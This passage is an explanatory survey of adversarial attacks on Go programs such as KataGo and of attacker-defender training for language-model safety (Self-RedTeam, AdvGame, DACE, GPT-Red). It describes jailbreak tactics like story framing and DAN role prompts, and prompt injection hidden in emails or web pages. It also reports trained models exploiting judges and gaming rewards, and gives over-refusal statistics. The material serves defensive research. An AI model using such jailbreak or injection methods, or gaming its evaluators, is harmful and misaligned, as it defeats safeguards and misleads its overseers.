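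More search does help. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found its last chance to win in each. They then gave it more visits in those positions:

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo preferred a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

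These games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary trained against far deeper searches and learned to set traps that take longer to close. In a sample of 25 games from each, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Two extra moves give a search many more sequences to check. With just five plausible moves at each turn, there are about 16,000 sequences of six moves and about 390,000 of eight.

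The adversary's training history also suggests that search stops the shallower attacks. Partway through training, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that had few liberties left, most of which weren't rings. This almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search. The adversary was mostly attacking rings by about 270 million training steps, but it didn't start to win consistently against KataGo with search until near 500 million, when its traps had become deeper.

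Unlimited search would eventually find the right move, but that may take far more search than any practical computer can do. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, again choosing the last point at which it could still have won. They gave it a billion visits in each position, and it chose a losing move in all five.

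## Did training against attackers fix the Go programs?

The cyclic attack is easy to stop once a player knows about it. The player only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties, and even an amateur can do that almost every time. A superhuman program ought to be able to learn this defense from examples, and researchers have tried several ways of teaching it.

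Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first adds ring positions to the program's training, the second trains the program in rounds against an adversary that also keeps learning, and the third replaces the convolutional network with a different design. The resulting programs rarely or never lost to the original adversary, but each lost to a new attacker trained or adapted against the finished defense.

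The researchers, several of whom had helped discover the attack, had two main criteria for success. The program should not lose through a blunder that an ordinary player would avoid, and nobody should be able to train a reliable attacker with little computing power. Go seemed a favorable setting because the attacker can only make legal moves, the programs already play far better than people, and playing well in a zero-sum game does not inherently conflict with being hard to exploit.

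### Ring positions in KataGo's training

Wu tried the simplest remedy first. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, describes how a small share of KataGo's self-play games has started, since December 2022, from positions in which the attack is already under way. Both sides then play on as usual, and the network learns from the results which rings are in danger. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

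The original adversary eventually stopped winning, although its win rate took several hundred million training steps to fall sharply. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training from where it had stopped, and it won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues adapted it again for two later networks:

| KataGo network | Cyclic adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
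|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring training | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | first adaptation | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | second adaptation | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | second adaptation | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | third adaptation | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | third adaptation | 65,536 | 56% |

The study's introduction reports a higher win rate of 92% for the adapted attacker, up from 0%, with 8% of the computation used on the defense. It doesn't state how many visits KataGo had in those games.

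Each network faced a different attacker, so the rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't mean that KataGo was getting worse. The third adaptation was a better attacker than the second. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained against that network. The 27% figure therefore understated how vulnerable the December network was.

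Between those two networks, in February 2024, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. This worked well against those attacks. By May, the second adaptation's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, a faster drop than the original adversary's. But after only 293 GPU-days of extra training, the third adaptation started winning again by building larger, oblong rings. That was about 0.7% of the computation used to train KataGo by then, or 9% including the training the adversary had inherited from its predecessors.

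### The gift attack

To look for weaknesses unrelated to rings, Tseng and colleagues took a version of the original adversary from before it had learned to exploit them and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. The researchers estimate that this network surpasses the best humans at 64 visits. Training the attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

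In this attack, KataGo adds a stone to a lone stone of its own, which lets the adversary capture both. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule called superko forbids this because it would restore an earlier position of the whole board. The exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, which is disastrous for KataGo. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. Giving up the two stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

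The adversary had first learned a different trick. It prolonged games with ko fights, in which the players take turns recapturing single stones, until they reached a limit of 900 moves. The training program then scored the unfinished board. Go's rules settle every finished game, but the score of an unfinished one is not a reliable result. Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins at the limit but would be losses if played out. They counted games that hit the limit as losses for the adversary, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then penalized these games more heavily than any ordinary loss, and the share fell to zero.

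The gift attack was easier to repair than the ring attack. It also worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. After the February 2024 update, it won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the May network. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions too, so the weakness had probably existed for some time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's ring training responded to attacks after people had found them. Tseng and colleagues automated the process in the hope of running out of new attacks. They started from the undefended 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

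1. Train the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stops improving.
2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary until it wins most games again, or until it has used up its computing budget.

During the first step, 18% of the victim's games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill. The victim learned only from its own moves, so a game against the adversary produced half as much training data as a self-play game. Games against the adversary therefore made up about 10% of the data, far more than in KataGo's main training.

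Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly the adversary plays Go. These are the final victim's results against the last adversary and two fresh ones:

| Attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
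| Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| First fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| First fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Second fresh adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |

The percentages in the last column somewhat understate how much computation the attacks took, because the victim's total includes KataGo's original training. The nine rounds, including training the adversaries, added about 6,600 GPU-days to the original 21,700. The first fresh adversary used about 1,400 GPU-days, roughly a fifth of what the rounds used.

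The final victim still beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, so it hadn't gone in circles like the rock-paper-scissors learner. Its pool of training games was large enough to keep the old attacks in it, although Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned that. The adversaries also improved steadily, and generally beat the older victims. The final victim lost because it faced a new attack, not because it had forgotten how to stop the earlier ones.

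The ninth adversary beat the victims from rounds five, six and eight, even when those victims searched deeply. The adversaries originally trained to beat them had done poorly, which made the victims seem safer than they were. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

### The same ring in new shapes

The first fresh adversary was the fairest test of the defense because it began from the same early, ringless version as the gift attack and never trained against the intermediate victims. It still learned to build rings, and after 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit undefended KataGo.

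Its rings look different from the original ones. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the project, describes a game in which the adversary first gets the victim to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones separated by two empty points. These are usually a good shape because they are hard to cut, but by move 102 they are part of a large ring. The adversary leaves many of its own stones open to capture on the next move. Instead of making one of these captures, the victim eventually fills its own group's last liberty.

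The other attacks varied the size and position of the ring, or the stones inside it. The ninth-round adversary preferred a very small inner group. These differences barely matter to a human, because the same defense works against all the ordinary rings, and against the fresh adversary's version the player only has to leave that last liberty open. The victims seem to have learned something narrower than "a ring can be captured", which would explain why changing the inner group was enough to fool them.

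The training also made the victim worse at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Some of this decline may have been unrelated to the attacks, because Tseng and colleagues had switched off several of KataGo's usual training features to keep the experiment simple, and had accepted in advance that the victim might lose some playing strength.

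### Replacing the convolutional network

If the mistake comes from passing information between neighboring points, a network that connects distant points directly might avoid it. A vision transformer does this by treating each part of an image, or here a board, as a separate item and letting every item use information from every other item within a single layer.

Tseng and colleagues trained a vision-transformer Go program from scratch through self-play, without any games by convolutional programs. It won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment, estimates that the program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same amount of search.

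The original adversary, which had never played against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The adversary built small groups inside the ring and crowded the board with stones. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where they are much shorter.

Fine-tuning the adversary for this attack took about 410 GPU-days, while the transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training. Including the original adversary's training, the attacker had used 4.7 times as much computation as the victim. The result is therefore good evidence that removing convolutions doesn't remove the weakness, but weak evidence about how hard it would be to attack a transformer trained for as long as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

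A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since done better on a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 24 openings from games between KataGo and the original adversary, all already containing rings, and had their networks play each opening 30 times against that adversary. The purely convolutional network lost to the attack 70% of the time, and the mixed network 24%. The mixed network was also much better at predicting who would end up owning the stones in the ring.

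Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against their network, and KataGo had also looked safe against the old one. But their experiment does help test whether self-play causes the weakness. After ruling out convolutions as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suggested self-play as a likely remaining one, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. Ju and colleagues' two networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings, so the weakness seems less specific to self-play. Human experts rarely build large rings either, so training on their games may leave the same gap.

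### Who has the advantage, attacker or defender?

Defending against a known attack takes little computation. In the first of the nine rounds, the victim's win rate against the original adversary leveled off after 14 GPU-days of training. Creating that adversary had taken 2,223 GPU-days, about 160 times as much. Over the whole experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims.

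The defender is far ahead by that measure, but it has to stop attacks that don't exist yet, because the attacker moves last and needs only one that works. If a victim had learned to handle rings in general, its 14 GPU-days could have given it lasting protection. These victims had to learn each variant separately, so the attacker regained the advantage every time the defender stopped training. Tseng and colleagues say the overall balance favors attackers.

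The defenses still made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of its games against undefended KataGo at ten million visits, while the best attack on a defended version won 56% at 65,536 visits, a much shallower search. The first fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the victim searched eight times as many positions, and further training didn't help. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly begun to win against deeper searches too. The December 2023 network also seemed to be open to fewer kinds of attack. The adversary trained against it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because few other shapes still worked.

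More search helps the defended programs but only partly solves the problem. Tseng and colleagues found that each program needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. Extra search therefore corrected the mistakes these adversaries exploit less efficiently than it corrects ordinary ones.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Nine rounds weren't enough, and nobody knows how many would be. Since producing attacks takes most of the computation, they suggest looking for ways that need less. One option is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside the victim's network directly instead of training an opponent to find board positions with the same effect. They also mention methods that train against a population of strategies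 or aim for an equilibrium, such as PSRO and DeepNash.

Another suggestion is to keep training the program while it is under attack, so that it could respond before the attacker had perfected its method. This would work better for a program that runs on its owner's servers than for KataGo, since anyone can download a KataGo network and practice against it in private.

### KataGo in 2026

In a conversation that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that nobody yet knows how to make a network reliable in ring positions, because there are too many possible cases. A ring often ends up in a capturing race, in which two groups each try to fill the other's liberties first. The result can depend on how many liberties the groups share, how large their eyes are, whether there is a ko between them, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. A network can learn most combinations and still fail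 on one it has not encountered in training, particularly if the ring is large. Wu said that people, by contrast, often understand the idea after a few examples.

An October 2025 update to KataGo also added an experimental feature for people who use the program to study positions. While the user explores a line of play, KataGo may find a good move it had overlooked, and it can then take that move into account when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature can help a user guide KataGo past a blind spot, but it was off by default and doesn't train the network. The release notes for KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), from May, list experimental support for training transformers.

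KataGo later released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, a service that analyzes Go games, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often. Better reading of ordinary fights may also help with rings, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows that the design alone does not guarantee this. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a newly trained attacker.

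In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb. According to the Chinese news site iFeng, he described making messy moves that the program passively follows until its position slowly dies. He said this works even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness then.

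Ke's remark agrees with Pelrine's nine-stone win in 2023, but it isn't a test result. He didn't say which program or version he meant, or report any games of his own. Clumsy play alone isn't enough, because the moves have to lead the program into a position it misjudges. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo a month before Ke's remark without using this tactic. Guancha reports that in the deciding game he avoided major fights and protected the lead from his two-stone handicap.

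## How are attacking and defending language models trained together?

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful help, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. Developers usually defend against jailbreaks in rounds, as in the Go example. People or programs search for jailbreaks that work on a finished model, the developer retrains the model to refuse them, and the search starts again on the new version.

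Each side in this cycle trains against a fixed opponent and tends to learn something too narrow. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained an attacker against a fixed defender and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort about 250 of its attacks into 35 known tactics. In 86% of them, the main tactic was to surround the request with a detailed story. They also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks. It soon handled nearly all of those safely, but it did less well on disguised requests from other collections. Their alternative, Self-RedTeam, trains the attacker and defender at the same time.

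### One round of the game

A round starts from a seed, which is a plain request from a large collection. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half are harmless but look similar, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker must rewrite a harmful seed so that it looks innocent but keeps its aim, and a harmless seed so that it looks suspicious but stays harmless. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A third model, the judge, then labels the prompt and the answer each as harmful or harmless, and marks whether the answer is a refusal.

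The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its answer and another for refusing correctly. If both amounts are 1, the scores are:

| Prompt, according to the judge | Defender's answer | For harmlessness | For refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | gives the harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
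| Harmless | helps | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | says something harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the same total with the opposite sign, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

The harmless seeds are there to prevent over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). If every prompt were harmful, a defender could get the top score by refusing everything. With an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages +1, one that refuses only harmful prompts averages +2, and one that never refuses averages 0.

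The attacker could still change the mix of harmful and harmless prompts by turning harmful seeds into harmless prompts, or the reverse. It therefore earns an extra reward when the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed. Half the seeds of each kind also go to the defender unchanged, so that it keeps practicing on plain requests.

### One network in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single network as attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. This saves the memory that a second model would need. Liu and colleagues also wanted to see whether a model could find its own blind spots. In each role, the model writes private reasoning before its public text. The opponent never sees the reasoning, and the judge doesn't score it, though both roles earn a small reward for following the required format.

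The attacker and defender push the same weights in opposite directions, and one may win most of the games. Suppose the defender scores +2 in three games and −2 in a fourth, so the attacker scores −2 three times and +2 once. Self-RedTeam normalizes each role's results separately by subtracting that role's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The attacker's failures then become −0.58 each and its one success becomes +1.73, three times as large. If all eight results were normalized together, the success would count only as much as one failure. Liu and colleagues found separate normalization critical for learning both roles. SPIRAL, the system that trained language models on text games, kept a separate average for each player position for a similar reason.

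A further penalty discourages the network from drifting away from its starting version, much like the magnets in the Stratego programs. This didn't prevent a decline in ordinary conversation. After training on the game alone, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with a stronger model's. Liu and colleagues then added 30,000 examples of the original model's own answers to ordinary requests to the training, and the win rate was 38.1%. But the model trained with these examples gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the disguised harmful prompts in a test called WildJailbreak, compared with 27.2% for the model trained without them.

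### What the training changed

Liu and colleagues trained five models of 3 to 14 billion weights, including a Llama model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. A run took about two to four hours on four H200 chips. They used 14 safety tests, made up of 11 sets of fixed prompts and three automated attackers. The table gives some of the results before and after training, in percent:

| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | Conversation win rate |
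|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2 → 0.5 | 86.6 → 53.9 | 99.2 → 96.6 | 21.1 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7 → 0.2 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 33.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.2 → 0.0 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 36.9 → 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 → 0.3 | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 24.7 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 55.3 → 1.9 | 99.1 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 80.6 | 19.7 → 16.3 |

The paper's headline figure is a cut in attack success of up to 95%. Llama's drop from 6.3% to 0.3% is a cut of that size, but it was measured on plain harmful requests, which the model already refused most of the time. On disguised requests, attack success fell by between 38% and 68% for the four ordinary models, which is still a large improvement for a few hours of training. The Qwen models kept their conversation quality, but both Llama models lost some.

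The evidence for training against an attacker that changes during training is good for some kinds of disguised prompts and mixed elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training defenders on fixed attacks, using the same extra conversation examples in both. Self-play did better on the disguised prompts in two collections, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, for all five models. For the largest Qwen model, the WildJailbreak figures were 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with fixed attacks (lower is better). On the seven other measures of harmful answers and refusals, fixed attacks gave slightly better results on five for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and on six for the ordinary Llama model.

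The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of the attacker trained against a fixed defender, by a measure that compares the meanings of prompts. They were only about 4% more diverse than those of an untrained attacker, so most of the 17.8% seems to be variety that the attacker facing a fixed defender lost in training. No single tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. These attacks were as varied as if they had used 4.6 of the 35 listed tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

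### A proof that the ideal defender is safe

Liu and colleagues also proved a theorem about where this training would end up if it went perfectly. In the simplified game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal, and between 0 and 1 for a safe answer, depending on how good it is. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, the defender's average score is v.

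1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0 whatever the attacker sent. At equilibrium no switch helps, so v is at least 0.
2. Suppose there were some prompt on which the equilibrium defender averaged less than 0. The attacker could switch to sending only that prompt. The defender's average would fall below 0, and therefore below v, so the attacker would gain.
3. But at equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching either. So no such prompt exists, including among prompts that the attacker never sends.

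Liu and colleagues conclude that the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. That follows if the defender always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a defender with a good average score can still occasionally give an unsafe answer. For example, a defender that scores −1 for an unsafe answer one time in ten and 0.5 the rest of the time averages 0.35.

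Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *MAGIC* with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender has to respond as well as possible to each prompt separately. When a refusal scores at least 0, this defender never gives an answer that scores below 0, because refusing would be better. This conclusion is stronger because it assumes a best response to every possible prompt, which is most of what the training was supposed to produce.

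### How far the theorem applies

Real training doesn't reach the equilibrium, and Self-RedTeam's attacker was evidently far from a best response. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless answers to that attacker nearly 100% of the time, but the trained models still gave harmful answers to 21% to 54% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. X-Teaming, an automated attacker that spreads a request over several turns of conversation, succeeded in 76% to 88% of its test cases against the Qwen models before training and 62% to 80% after.

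"Safe" in the theorem also means whatever the judge scores as safe. If the judge scores some kind of harm as safe, even a perfect equilibrium defender may produce it. There is some evidence that the measured gains didn't come only from fitting one judge's errors, though several judges can make the same error. Liu and colleagues repeated the training of one Qwen model with a judge from a different family and got slightly better results, and the tests with automated attackers used yet other judges.

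The rewards used in practice weaken the proof more than Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In the table of scores above, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge considers harmless gets 0, so a score of at least 0 no longer guarantees a safe answer. The rewards for format and faithful rewriting aren't offset by opposite rewards for the other player, so the full game isn't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as limits on which strategies the players may use, and argue that the theorem then holds unchanged.

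But those limits seem to exclude the strategies on which the proof depends. The defender can't fall back on refusing everything, because it must not refuse harmless requests. The attacker must also remain able to write harmless prompts, so it can't send one harmful prompt forever. A different fallback, a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones, could probably repair the first step, but this assumes the defender can already tell them apart. Even a repaired theorem would cover only attackers that obey the limits, which real attackers don't have to do.

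### Separate models and swapped rewards

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to both the shared network and the zero-sum reward. They argue that a network that can write strong attacks under the right instructions is therefore an unsafe defender. A shared network may also refuse when it is supposed to attack. Liu and colleagues found that their Llama model, when playing the attacker, refused about 25% of the requests to rewrite a prompt, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1% or fewer.

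The objection to the zero-sum reward is that it makes the attacker's job too easy. The attacker can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which neither deflects a harmful request nor helps with a harmless one. AdvGame, the method proposed instead, rewards the attacker for reaching its own goal rather than for lowering the defender's score. On a harmful seed, the defender's goal is to deflect and the attacker's is to make it comply. On a harmless seed, the two goals are switched. Gibberish earns neither side anything. The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, where gibberish in reply to a harmful prompt would score 0 for both sides if the reward amounts were equal. For the attacker, that is better than a refusal but worse than real harmful help.

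AdvGame also changes how the judge works. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender answers each version twice. The judge picks the better answer to each version, then compares the two versions by those better answers. A version that changes the meaning of the seed loses automatically. Training then makes each winner more likely and each loser less likely, using a method called direct preference optimization:

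loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the winning text and l the losing one, π is the probability that the current model gives a text, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, π equals π₀ and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the winning text becomes twice as likely and the losing text half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

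These are the results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, in percent. PAIR and GCG are automated attackers that adapt to the model under test:

| | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench jailbreaks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Attack success, GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
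| Disguised harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |

AdvGame answers slightly fewer of the disguised harmless requests than the other two models, but it gives far fewer harmful answers and resists PAIR much better. It does no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which adds unreadable strings of characters to a prompt; Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained it only against readable attacks. AdvGame's training runs had up to 48 hours on 16 H200 chips, while Self-RedTeam's took about two to four hours on four, so the comparison doesn't show how much the design of the game contributed.

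Their tests of AdvGame's own parts are more informative about that. Again the numbers are percentages of harmful answers from the Qwen model, and DAN is a set of jailbreaks that tell the model to act as a character without rules:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
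| No running average of the weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

In the full method, a running average of each model's recent weights writes the attacks and answers used in training, and this steadied the learning. It mattered most, followed by judging answers in pairs. Training the attacker helped as well, but by less, which fits the mixed results from Self-RedTeam. (OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacker against many defenders at once, also reports better defenders from trained attackers than from frozen ones.)

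When the judge scored answers one at a time, the rewards during training looked better but the finished model was worse. Using a smaller judge had a similar effect. Paulus and colleagues suspect the models were learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Low attack success through refusals

A defender can look very safe because it refuses nearly everything. Paulus and colleagues tested several defended Llama models of the same size on the two halves of WildJailbreak, one with disguised harmful requests and the other with harmless requests that look like jailbreaks:

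| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvGame | 6.4% | 69.9% |
| AdvGame with individual scores | 1.5% | 45.6% |
| LifelongSA | 0.1% | 11.2% |

LifelongSA, an earlier method that trains attacker and defender in turn, has by far the lowest attack success in the table, but it answers only one harmless request in nine. It started from a slightly older Llama model, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Self-RedTeam's score for harmless requests is lower in this table than the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues measured. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy from the published code and used a different judge.

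They attribute AdvGame's low score to a weak Llama attacker, which rarely wrote harmless prompts that looked suspicious enough to draw a refusal, so the defender got little practice at answering them. Training therefore needs a good attacker as much for harmless prompts as for harmful ones. On Qwen, a better attacker, the score fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

An easy test can also miss over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning from Self-RedTeam, the Llama defender gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. It answered 98.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which mostly checks whether alarming words (as in "kill a Linux process") trigger a refusal. But it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests built like jailbreaks.

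### Giving the attacker a head start

Attacking is harder to learn than defending. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that when both models start without practice, the defender dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. This is a particular problem for the paper's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Like many of the problem-setting loops, GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward.

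They therefore trained the attacker alone first, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The success rate of a 7-billion-weight Qwen attacker on a set of harmful requests rose from about 16% to 72.5%. Models with their refusals removed did poorly at this (an 8-billion-weight Llama model reached 14%), so removing refusals isn't enough to make a model a good attacker. They then trained the attacker against a defender that was also learning, alternating updates between the two models every ten steps.

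The attacker also gets feedback when its attack fails. One judge score measures how far the defender's answer fulfilled the harmful request, and another measures whether the attacker's prompt was coherent and kept to the request. GRPO normally adds such scores together before comparing attempts, so a score that varies little can have little effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalize each score separately before combining them. They also had to block some shortcuts. Some attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt, so doing this now scores zero. A defender also scores zero if it answers an English request in another language.

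They then left out one part at a time and ran each version three times. On WildJailbreak, the defender gave harmful answers to 21.8% of disguised requests with the full method, 32.1% without the attacker's head start, and 30.4% without the separate normalization. Results for the incomplete versions varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 15 to 17 percentage points, so three runs are weak evidence that either part helps.

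A stronger attacker seemed to produce a safer defender. When the attacker had 14 billion weights instead of 7 billion, harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the share of disguised harmless requests that the defender answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, so some of the extra safety may have come from over-refusal.

### Narrow attackers and forgetful defenders

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker that came to rely on a few ways of framing a request, even though the defender kept changing. The researchers tried two techniques to encourage more varied wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other didn't change the attacker's main tactic. The defender still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the DAN prompts, possibly because it had trained against such a narrow range of attacks.

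Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, a method from November 2026, treat this as one of two failures that feed each other. An attacker that uses few tactics trains a narrow defender. And as the attacker moves on to new tactics, the defender may lose its resistance to old ones. They measure the forgetting by replaying attacks that worked at an earlier time t₀ against the defender at a later time t:

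F(t₀, t) = average of [success rate at t − success rate at t₀]

A positive value means that the defender has become more vulnerable to its old attacks.

To keep the attacks varied, DACE sorts them into a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. An attack from the emptiest cell gets a full bonus, and one from an overcrowded cell gets none. If the attack fails, the bonus is halved. This discourages the attacker from rewording old attacks. However, the attacker declares which cell each attack belongs to, so it could in principle get the bonus by mislabeling them. Yu and colleagues check for this only after training.

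Against forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks and replays them to the defender. In the Go experiments, a large pool of past games had prevented forgetting by accident. DACE keeps two counts for each stored attack, s for successes and f for failures, and estimates its chance of working as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new entry has one success and no failures, so its estimate is 2/3. Both counts shrink by 10% at the start of each round, because evidence about an older version of the defender is worth less. If the defender then resists the attack, the entry has 0.9 successes and 1 failure, and its estimate is 0.49. DACE deletes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2, so it keeps this one after a single refusal, which may be luck. If the defender resists again in the next round, the estimate drops to 0.38, the counts add up to 2.71, and DACE deletes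 the attack.

DACE randomly draws a success rate for each attack from the range that the attack's counts make plausible, then replays the attack with the highest draw. This favors attacks that keep working, but sometimes picks one with little evidence either way. Yu and colleagues report that their defender got better at resisting unfamiliar kinds of attack without losing general ability.

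## What did attacker and defender training do for OpenAI's models?

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame trained fairly small models in short runs. OpenAI has tried the same idea at the scale of its commercial models. In July 2026 it presented GPT-Red, an attacker trained with about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's paper on the project, this was the largest documented safety training run.

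GPT-Red mainly practices prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads, to make it act against its user or developer. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user wants harmful help. An injection is direct if the person chatting with the model tries to override the developer's rules, and indirect if a third party hides the instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Indirect injections matter most for agents, which can send messages, run programs and spend money.

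OpenAI trains its models to rank text by its source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by a tool, such as a search result, ranks below both. A prompt injection succeeds when the model follows lower-ranking text over higher-ranking text.

Developers already trained models on injections written by people or by untrained attacker models, but those collections are small. OpenAI wanted an attacker that could keep producing new attacks as its models improved.

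### What the attacker can see and change

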